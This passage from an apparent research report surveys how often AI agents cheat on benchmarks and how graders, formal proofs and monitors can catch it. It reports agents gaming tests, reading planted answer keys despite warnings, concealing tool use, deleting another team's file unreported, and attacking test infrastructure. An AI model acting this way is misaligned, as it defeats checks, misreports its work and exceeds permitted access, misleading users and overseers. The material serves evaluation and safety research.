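2. Assemble chains of 5, 20 and 80 jobs, using easier jobs for the longer chains, so that about half of honest attempts pass at every length. If failures were independent, each job would need a success rate of 87.1, 96.6 and 99.1 percent respectively. Real agents can go back and fix mistakes, so the researchers should measure the pass rate of each whole chain and adjust it.
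3. Connect each job only to the next one, and give every job and every connection the same number of tests. A chain of 80 then has 79 connections to test instead of 3,160 possible pairs, so coverage stays constant without an enormous test suite.
4. Keep the instructions and tools the same, and give the agent time and tokens in proportion to the length of the chain.
5. Plant a file with the expected final output, and log automatically when the agent first lists the file, when it opens it, and whether it submits the contents. A grader outside the agent's reach recomputes the result.

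The file should be in the same place at every length. If attempts still increase with length, the agent may have had more time to notice the file, or it may have become more willing to use it. Telling the agent at the start of half the runs where the file is would help to separate these explanations. Another set of chains could have one planted file for every five jobs, to show what happens when the number of exploits grows with the length of the work.

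A second set of chains should keep each job equally hard at every length, so that honest success falls as the chain grows. If cheating rises in this set but not in the first, the cause is difficulty. The same chains could also test openness if one version of the instructions forbids reading the planted file and another doesn't mention it.

The experiment would need far more data than the existing ones. Reliably distinguishing a 5 percent attempt rate from a 10 percent one (with 80 percent power at the usual 5 percent significance level) takes about 430 independent episodes per length. Thaman had 65, across 13 models. Because exploits cluster on particular tasks, the researchers would need many different chains and several runs of each, rather than 430 runs of one chain. The 80-job chains would be the most expensive part, but simple jobs should keep the cost well below that of *SWE-Marathon*.

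## If exploits are available, do current models use them?

Widely used benchmarks contain plenty of exploits, and models find many of them when told to cheat. Without that instruction, models have cheated in anywhere from under 1 percent to 100 percent of episodes, and the rate depends at least as much on the test as on the model. The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic did very well on an independent test published in December 2026. The highest rates on long, hard tasks come from earlier models, so the results are difficult to compare.

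### What models find when told to cheat

For their October 2026 paper, Zeng and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to cheat on the 1,860 command-line tasks. The models knew each task but couldn't see the grader's code. They found working exploits for 22 percent of the tasks, including 47 of the 89 in Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark within the collection. Of the 4,848 passing runs, a language model judged three quarters to be cheats. In the rest, the agent had solved the task properly despite the instruction to cheat. The researchers checked by hand the first 49 tasks with a confirmed cheat and found no false alarms.

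Many of the tricks are simple. One task asked for a script that diagnoses failing disks from their sensor data. The agent's script ignored the data and based its reports on the disks' names, such as "healthy_ssd" and "failing_hdd". Another task asked the agent to change the order in which a server starts its services. The grader searched the configuration file for a certain line, so the agent added that line as a comment, which has no effect on the order.

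The true share of exploitable tasks is probably much higher than 22 percent. In a later experiment, the researchers gave newer models three tries at each of 102 Terminal Bench tasks. Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully on 87 percent of the tasks when the grader's code was hidden and on all of them when it was visible. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 37 to 95 percent. The tasks aren't a random sample, because the researchers kept only those that a weaker model could solve honestly. Still, when a search finds no exploit in a task like these, the most likely reason is that the attacker couldn't see enough of the grader.

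### An answer key left in the folder

These attacks measure ability. To measure propensity on similar tasks, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* took 89 tasks from a revised Terminal Bench, planted the official solution and the grader's tests in a folder named "admin" in each, and logged every time an agent opened them. Five models tried each task once under each of five instructions, and in most conditions 86 to 89 of a model's 89 runs finished. The tasks are fairly short. For three quarters of them, models took 15 minutes or less on average to reach an honest solution.

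The table combines the two studies. The first column of figures shows how often an attempt succeeded when Zeng and colleagues told the model to cheat but hid the grader's code. The other columns show how often models opened the planted files.

| Model | Told to cheat | No instruction about cheating | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to open solutions or tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.9% | 30.7% | 17.4% | 1.1% |
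| GPT-5.6 Sol | 43.5% | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 47.7% | 59.8% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.2 | Not tested | 44.9% | 25.0% | 3.4% |
| Kimi K3 | Not tested | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0.0% |

Of the three models in both studies, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the least successful at cheating when asked to and the most likely to open the planted files. Opening a labelled folder takes almost no skill, unlike finding a flaw in a real grader, so the planted files come closer to measuring what a model is willing to do.

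But opening a file is only weak evidence of dishonesty. The note in the folder only explains what the files are for and doesn't forbid anything, although the paper describes it as indicating that agents shouldn't explore the folder. In one run, Claude Opus 5 told the user in its final report that it had read the tests and the reference solution, and offered to redo the work without them, which a user could reasonably accept.

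The case is stronger when agents open the files after a warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro opened them in 52 of 87 runs with the general warning, compared with 41 of 86 without it. The increase could be chance, but the warning didn't help. In one run, the model considered whether the official solution counted as an exploit, then decided that copying it was valid problem-solving. GLM 5.2 was given a more specific instruction not to read the contents of the admin folder, and in one run it reasoned that it could still execute the scripts inside.

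For the other four models, the general warning cut the rate roughly in half, and naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated the behavior. A developer can give the general warning on any task, but must know the exploit in advance to give the specific one. A developer who knows that an answer key is exposed would do better to remove it.

### Gray Swan's ordinary tasks

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the safety-testing company Gray Swan (launched December 1, 2026) covers a wider range of cheating. It scores 20 models on reward hacking by the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan repeated each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

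| Model | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. The result belongs to the exploitable surface, even though it involved no test-suite trick, because the agent freed the space in a way the person who asked would object to. Freeing up space takes only a few commands, so at least some of the scenarios are short.

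If each scenario had one variant, each model would have 125 runs, and 0.8 percent would be a single run. Some of the other scores don't fit 125 runs, so the real number must be somewhat different, but it is evidently small enough for chance to affect the scores. For example, the margin of error for Claude Opus 5.5 gives a range of 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The order of the best few models therefore means little, but the gap between 0.8 and 62.8 percent is far too large to be due to chance.

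### Breaking the rules in hacking tests

The range was narrower in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. The agents had to find a hidden string by hacking into a simulated system. This can take several steps, such as taking apart a program and then exploiting a flaw in it. Because the task itself required hacking, cheating meant going outside the permitted target or breaking an explicit rule. Typical examples were searching the internet for a solution and attacking the computer that ran the test.

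Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model. The models tried to cheat in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of their runs, or about 37 to 67 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* identifies GPT-5.4 as the model with the highest rate. These rates count attempts and are minimums, because the language model that screened the runs may have missed some. People at AISI also read the records by hand, and to their knowledge no cheat has made it into the institute's published results.

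The most extreme attempt came on a task that a configuration mistake had made impossible. The model ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert. This fits the evidence that agents cheat more when they can't pass honestly. Asking the models afterwards was not much use, since they called their cheating wrong less than half the time.

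A second study of hacking tasks found far more successful cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three sets of instructions, once per combination, and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary instructions, models passed 41.5 percent of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1 percent of the time. Models passed by cheating in about 15 percent of these runs, which accounts for 37.1 percent of the passes.

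Kouremetis contrasts the 37.1 percent with a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3 percent of the logs from Cybench, a set of hacking problems. The 37.1 percent is a share of passes rather than of all runs, and using all runs for both figures reduces the gap from over a hundredfold to about fiftyfold. The choice of models, access to published solutions and the thoroughness of the audit could all contribute to the gap.

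Adding the harshest warning, which listed forbidden behaviors and threatened automatic failure, cut what Kouremetis calls cheat propensity from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and the remaining cheating attempts shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure.

### Longer software tasks

Rates can also be very high on tasks that take people hours or longer. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release on software tasks of widely varying length, and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had run with the same agent software. Rogero reports, for example, that the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal the secret tests, and extracted hidden source code describing the expected answer on another.

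METR uses the suite to estimate a model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate is 11.3 hours if runs that passed by cheating count as failures and over 270 hours if they count as successes, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*. The higher figure is outside the range in which METR trusts its test.

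The gap also suggests that the model cheated on long tasks, because cheating only on short ones could hardly have moved the estimate so far. Going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings. If the success rate falls by five percentage points with each doubling, for example, cheating must have added about 23 points to the success rate on long tasks. If the rate falls more slowly, less cheating would have the same effect. The gap doesn't establish that the model cheated more often on long tasks than on short ones; that would require the cheating rate at each length.

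In an earlier report on February and March 2026, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 percent of its attempts on an early version of MirrorCode, where agents rebuild whole programs without seeing the source code. Rogero says the model used elaborate methods to steal the grading criteria from the testing software. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face to try to fool the test's automatic scorer.

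Cursor's June 2026 audit found a high rate of exploitation by a simpler method. Across 731 bug-fixing episodes from SWE-bench Pro, 63 percent of Claude Opus 4.8 Max's successes came from runs in which it had retrieved a known fix. In SWE-Marathon's much longer projects, Claude Opus 4.8 submitted a deliberate bypass in only 1 of 100 episodes.

### One model, very different rates

Claude Opus 4.6 has been through enough tests to show how little a single rate says about a model:

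| Test | Length of an episode | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | Up to 10 million tokens | Attempts to find the answer key | At most 1.4% of runs |
| PostTrainBench | Up to 10 hours | Contaminated training data | 14% of runs |
| BAITBENCH | A short prediction project | Results that rely on a planted leak, including careless ones | 76.1% of runs |
| Early MirrorCode | Rebuilding a whole program | Attempts to cheat | About 80% of attempts |

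Episode length doesn't explain the order of the rates. BrowseComp runs can be very long and have the lowest rate, while BAITBENCH's small projects have nearly the highest. The rates differ partly because BAITBENCH counts mistakes that the other tests would not. Difficulty may also contribute, because Opus 4.6 answered about 84 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly and seldom needed a shortcut.

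The newer Claude Opus 5 varies just as much. It cheated on at most 2 percent of the *EvilGenie* contest problems, in 14.1 percent of Gray Swan's runs and on at least 78 percent of ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks, and it opened the planted answer key in 30.7 percent of runs where it was given no warning. The ranking of models also changes between benchmarks. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* ran four models on both its own benchmark and ImpossibleBench, and GLM 5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. To predict how a model will behave on a certain kind of work, a buyer or regulator therefore needs a test that resembles that work.

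### Is training removing the habit?

The newest models' low scores could mean that developers are training models not to cheat. Gray Swan's results give this some support. On the same scenarios, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1 percent of runs and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1 percent. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private, so Anthropic can't have trained the model on them. Google's scores also fell sharply from Gemini 3.8 Flash to the Gemini 4 models, but Flash models are Google's smaller line, so size may explain some of the difference.

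Similarly, AISI found no clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more or less often, and infers that the details of training matter a great deal. Large differences between models on identical tasks, like those in SWE-Marathon, are consistent with that inference. But greater skill can also lower the cheating rate, as the trend on *EvilGenie* illustrates, because a model that solves more problems honestly has fewer occasions to cheat.

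Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't stop models from cheating by itself, and may make them cheat more. Rogero describes an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organization, that examined what o3 does when a person's instructions conflict with what the grader rewards. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the grader rewards. If newer models do cheat less, their developers have probably fixed exploitable graders, penalized cheating or both, and they would have to keep doing so as tasks change.

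Another possibility is that the low rates hold only on tests that are short, familiar or easy to recognize as tests. Results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this explanation. The model cheated on at most 2 percent of the *EvilGenie* problems, yet METR detected a record rate on its own suite, which includes much longer tasks. The suites also differ in difficulty and instructions, so length may not be the reason.

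A new model can still take a shortcut every time if the wording allows it. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated a test in which GPT-6 Astra plays one game against a leading chess program and the instructions describe the game as a measure of "your ability". A chess engine was available on the same computer. Astra used it in all 20 attempts, winning 19 games and drawing the other. It never mentioned the engine in its final answer.

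Hoang then added a file defining "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning. Astra read the definition, did not use the engine in any of its five attempts, and lost. Five games is a small sample, but such a complete reversal is very unlikely to be chance. The model apparently exploited the rule only when it was unclear, so this is partly a problem of openness. Its failure to mention the engine is harder to excuse, since a player who honestly believed engines were allowed would have no reason to leave it out.

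It is difficult to determine whether models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that METR considered it a good sign that the model's cheating was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. But Apollo Research found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did. The newer model may notice tests less often, or it may notice them just as often without writing it down. A folder named "admin" with the answers inside could easily look like a trap, in which case the measured rates at which models use planted files would be too low.

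Records of real use avoid this problem. The research group Transluce searched coding sessions with actual users for cases where the agent lied about success or weakened the checks on its work. Rogero reports that both behaviors were common and that nearly 2 percent of the sessions contained flagrant or highly consequential cases. These behaviors only partly overlap with reward hacking, and a user who reads the code is a different grader from a test suite. Still, the result suggests that the behavior isn't confined to benchmarks.

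Even an accurate score of 0.8 percent could correspond to different risks of cheating on a long project. If each of 100 jobs like Gray Swan's had an independent 0.8 percent chance of cheating, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 55 percent. But a model that cheats in a fifth of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24 would get the same score, and its risk would depend on whether the project includes that kind of situation. A test of the newest models on projects the size of MirrorCode's, with known exploits at several points, would show which description is closer.

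## Can an open task be turned into one that is easy to check?

An open task can only partly be turned into one that is easy to check. A developer can require a proof, split the work into small graded parts, or recompute the result on a machine that the agent never touched. Each method removes some exploits, but somebody still has to decide what the proof should establish, how much each part is worth, or which result matters. An agent can exploit a bad decision even when the checking is flawless.

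Suppose someone asks an agent to "make this service faster", where the service takes orders for a web shop. The request doesn't specify which pages should get faster, whether the average or the slowest response matters, or what has to stay the same. In *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, Lorica (2026) describes an agent that passed the tests after making a database six times faster by no longer storing data.

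### Demanding a proof

A formal specification is a precise statement of what a program must do. For a sorting program, it might require the output to be in order and to contain exactly the same items as the input. If the author forgets the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies the specification. Dafny and Verus, like Lean, can check a proof that a program meets its specification on every possible input, which ordinary tests can't do.

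Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine models thousands of specifications and asked for programs with proofs. At least one model succeeded on 82 percent of the tasks in Dafny, 44 percent in Verus and 27 percent in Lean. The best single model for each language reached 68, 31 and 18 percent. In a small random sample of the successes, the researchers found that about 9 percent of the specifications were too weak and another 15 percent were poor translations from another source. Roughly a quarter of the sampled proofs were therefore valid but established something other than the intended result.

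Models have more trouble when they must also write the specification. *VeriContest* (2026), a benchmark of programming-contest problems, reports that the strongest model wrote a correct program for 97.5 percent of the problems but an adequate specification for only 57.2 percent. The model succeeded at proofs 13.8 percent of the time and at all three together 6.8 percent of the time. The proof rate may already be out of date, since a paper from October is titled *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026). Better provers don't fix a bad specification, though. In *The proof is in the spec*, a post on a verification company's blog, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specification and modelling as proofs have become easier to produce.

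A model writing a specification can also mistake a bug for the intended behavior. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines specifications that accepted faulty programs. Such cases were fairly rare, but in more than half of them (82 percent for GPT-5.5) the faulty program had misled the model. In the rest, the specification was just too weak.

The share of programs that a verifier accepts can be nearly meaningless by itself. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce a published method that writes programs by way of Dafny. On a set of simple coding tasks, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the programs. But 94.7 percent of the accepted ones had no postcondition, a statement of what must be true when the program finishes, and only 1.9 percent had one that referred to a definition in the specification.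 The method puts the expected results into statements that Dafny assumes instead of proving, so Dafny had checked such things as whether the program terminates, but hardly ever whether its answer is right. (The 1.9 percent is a little harsh, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition.)

Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires such a reference, but 11.5 percent of the programs it verified on one benchmark and 14.8 percent on another failed hidden tests. The researchers give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the result isn't negative, the program can return 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 and still pass verification.

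Developers can avoid much of this by proving a property that every program should have. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs rule out crashes and memory errors for inputs under 64 megabytes in a modelled computing environment. This is valuable for security, but the proofs don't show that a library returns correct answers.

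Faults can also survive in the parts that the proof leaves out. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026), an account of security software written by AI agents, describes a transposed key derivation that met every proof obligation, and an agent that got round a weak check and reported success. *log who watches the watchers* describes a bug hunt in lean-zip, a verified compression program. The article's author removed the theorems and documentation, so that Claude wouldn't know the code was verified, and told it to look for bugs. Both bugs Claude found were outside the proofs, one in a part that no specification covered and the other in the software that runs Lean programs.

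### The old program as the specification

Nobody has to write a specification for the web shop from scratch, because the existing service already defines the right responses. Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, use this idea. An agent gets a function $f$ and must produce a faster function $f'$ with a proof that

$$\forall x,\ f(x) = f'(x).$$

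Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol did this for 156 of 189 short functions. The median speed-up over all 189 was only 1.12 times. A few functions became thousands of times faster, for example when the agent replaced a long sum with a formula.

This stops an agent from storing answers for the inputs it knows the grader will time and returning nonsense for everything else. The agent can still tune the program for those inputs.

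For a whole service, the method has large gaps. The proofs don't cover input and output, so if the shop saves its orders to disk, an agent could speed it up by not saving them. The proof also requires a faster function to keep the old one's bugs, such as rounding prices wrongly. The code has to be in Lean, so Ye and colleagues had agents translate 17 real applications into it. They checked the translations by testing, so it isn't proved that they match the original programs. After the verified rewrites, the translated applications ran 1.12 times faster on average but were still almost seven times slower than the originals.

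### Splitting the work into small parts

Replicating a research paper takes an expert days, and grading one attempt can take tens of hours. In *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues made the grading manageable by splitting the replication of 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 small criteria. Each set of criteria forms a tree. At the top is the whole replication, below it are the paper's main contributions, and at the ends of the branches are single requirements that a judge marks as passed or failed. They come in three kinds:

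- The code appears to implement something correctly.
- A particular experiment has actually run.
- The output matches a result in the paper.

Each heading's score is the weighted average of the scores directly below it, all the way up to the top. An LLM judge grades each requirement separately, which costs about $66 per attempt. Compared with human grades, the judge's F1 score, which accounts for both wrongly failed and wrongly passed requirements, was 0.83 out of 1.

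Writing the tree takes the expert judgment that grading no longer requires. Each tree took several weeks to write, with help from an author of the paper, and every weight was chosen by hand. The papers also already existed, so their authors knew which results a replication should produce. No one could write such a tree in advance for a project whose outcome is unknown.

Here is a small tree for the web shop, with equally weighted requirements within each branch:

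| Branch | Weight | Requirements passed | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 40 | 4 of 4 | 40 |
| Correct behavior | 40 | 9 of 10 | 36 |
| Running costs | 20 | 2 of 2 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 15 of 16 | 96 |

The shop fails the requirement that orders survive a restart, yet its score of 96 looks excellent. Starace and colleagues designed their trees so that meeting every requirement under a heading means meeting the heading, but this holds only for a perfect score. Below that, points for minor requirements can offset a major failure, as in the medical rubrics.

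An AI can also earn points for parts of a task without succeeding at the whole. In a cheaper version of PaperBench, the judge grades only whether the code looks right, without running it. OpenAI's o1 scored 43.4 percent on that version and 24.4 percent on the full one. Across o1's attempts, the two scores had a correlation of 0.48, so the code score accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the full score.

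A grader can multiply scores instead of adding them, so that speed can't make up for wrong answers. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of successive changes to the same software, uses the reward $c \cdot v$ for its optimization tasks, where $c$ is 1 if the outputs are correct and $v$ is 1 if the program is fast enough. The shop would get zero. However, an agent that has to meet every requirement at once passes honestly less often, so training is more likely to reinforce cheats, as it is on long tasks.

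Multiplication also doesn't help with a requirement that nobody wrote down or tested properly. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) describes AI-built data stores that had to pass five crash-safety tests before their speed counted. The paper still marks some of the speed-ups as reward hacks. Ye and colleagues cite a sixfold speed-up of this kind. It is probably the case Lorica describes, in which the program regenerated the test values when asked for them instead of storing them.

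### Recomputing the result

After the agent finishes, PaperBench's evaluators also copy its files to a fresh machine and run its script there, which separates real output from numbers the agent typed into a file earlier. However, the agent wrote that script, and the judge doesn't see the rest of the source code when it checks whether a result matches the paper. It sees the script, the log and the output files. A program that just printed the published numbers might earn the points for matching results, though it would lose the points for working code.

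The check is stronger if the evaluator also supplies the data and the measuring code. For the web shop, it could work like this:

1. Install the old and new versions on identical machines that the agent can't reach.
2. Send both the same recorded requests, which the agent has never seen, and compare the responses and the saved orders.
3. Restart both and check that the orders are still there.
4. Time both from outside, alternating between them many times.

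Alternation matters because timing is noisy. One study, cited by Ye and colleagues, timed 500 pairs of identical programs and measured an average "speed-up" of 1.12 times. Ye and colleagues report a gain of the same size for whole applications, though they ran repeated paired trials to guard against this noise. The agent also shouldn't get a score after every attempt, because it could gradually fit its work to the hidden requests.

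This procedure would expose missing orders and faked timings, but somebody still has to choose the requests. Suppose 90 percent of them are for product pages, which drop from 100 to 50 milliseconds, and 10 percent are for checkout, which rises from 100 to 300. The average falls from 100 to 75 milliseconds, although checkout takes three times as long. No measurement can settle whether the service got faster, because that depends on what the owner cares about.

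Other claims vary in how far an outsider can recompute them:

| Claim | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|
| This model answers 91 percent of questions correctly | Run it on new questions with known answers |
| The new method caused the improvement | Repeat the experiment with and without it, budget permitting |
| The code is easy to maintain | Ask programmers, or wait until someone has to change it |
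| Nobody has done this before | Search for an earlier case, which can refute the claim but not confirm it |
| The result is important | Ask experts, or wait to see whether anyone uses it |

*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, divides verifying a reward into checking that the record matches what the agent did and checking that real evidence supports the claims. A research report can pass both checks and still present something trivial or well known. Recomputing a result also repeats any flaws in the method. For example, if test answers have leaked into the training data, a rerun on the same data gives the same inflated score.

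Copied work can also pass a rerun. PaperBench forbids agents from using the original authors' code, but a separate search of the agents' logs found that 10 of 646 runs had used forbidden sources, and the results of those runs could still have been reproducible.

### Four graders for coding agents

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, argues that none of these graders is enough alone. It says a grader should be cheap enough for training, close to what the user wants, and hard to fool, but that existing graders usually meet two of these three criteria. Tests are cheap and fairly hard to fool but capture little of the user's intention, LLM judges capture more but are easier to fool, and human experts are too expensive to grade millions of attempts.

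The team tried four graders, each on a different kind of work:

| Grader | Kind of work | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Test suite | Fixing bugs in existing software | Copied fixes, and tests that didn't match the instructions |
| LLM judge with a rubric, reading code and screenshots | Web pages | Faults that appear only when someone uses the page |
| Reactions of real users | Everyday programming | A clear verdict on most of the work, since 77 percent of replies were neutral |
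| Agent that inspects and tests the code | Whole programs written from a description | Bugs in code that it read but never ran |

The judge of web pages also gave higher scores to longer code, so models learned to pad their code. A replacement judge that clicks through the page in a real browser avoided this problem. The inspecting agent sometimes repaired the program before grading it, or explained away failed tests. With better instructions, it picked the best of up to four programs on 67 percent of tasks, up from 58 percent, but an even more detailed version lowered this to 60 percent.

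The best evidence for combining graders comes from the bug-fixing tasks. The team added a monitor that reads the record of each run and penalizes shortcuts such as looking up the published fix. These are averages over three benchmarks:

| | Tests only | Tests and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a detected shortcut | 37.8% | 1.3% |
| Passes with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passes without one | 40.2% | 60.5% |
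| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The monitored model scored about eight points lower on the tests, but it solved far more tasks without a detected shortcut. This result is slightly less reliable than it looks, because the same monitor both penalized shortcuts and measured them. If a model learned to hide its shortcuts, those solutions would be counted in the third row of the table instead of the second. The team tried to prevent this by having another agent look for new tricks throughout training and adding them to the monitor's list.

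The four graders scored different tasks, so the paper can't show which is best or how much combining all four would add. Still, its conclusion that developers need several kinds of check, and must keep updating them as models improve, fits the results of *SWE-Marathon*, where layered defenses stopped every bypass that the audit found.

The team also claims, more broadly, that a perfect grader isn't a realistic target. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can decide for every program whether it behaves as intended. But a grader doesn't have to decide every case. It can reject any program that lacks a valid proof, as Ye and colleagues do, though it will also reject some correct programs. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such a grader, but the grader can still accept a wrong program if the specification omits a requirement, such as saving the orders.
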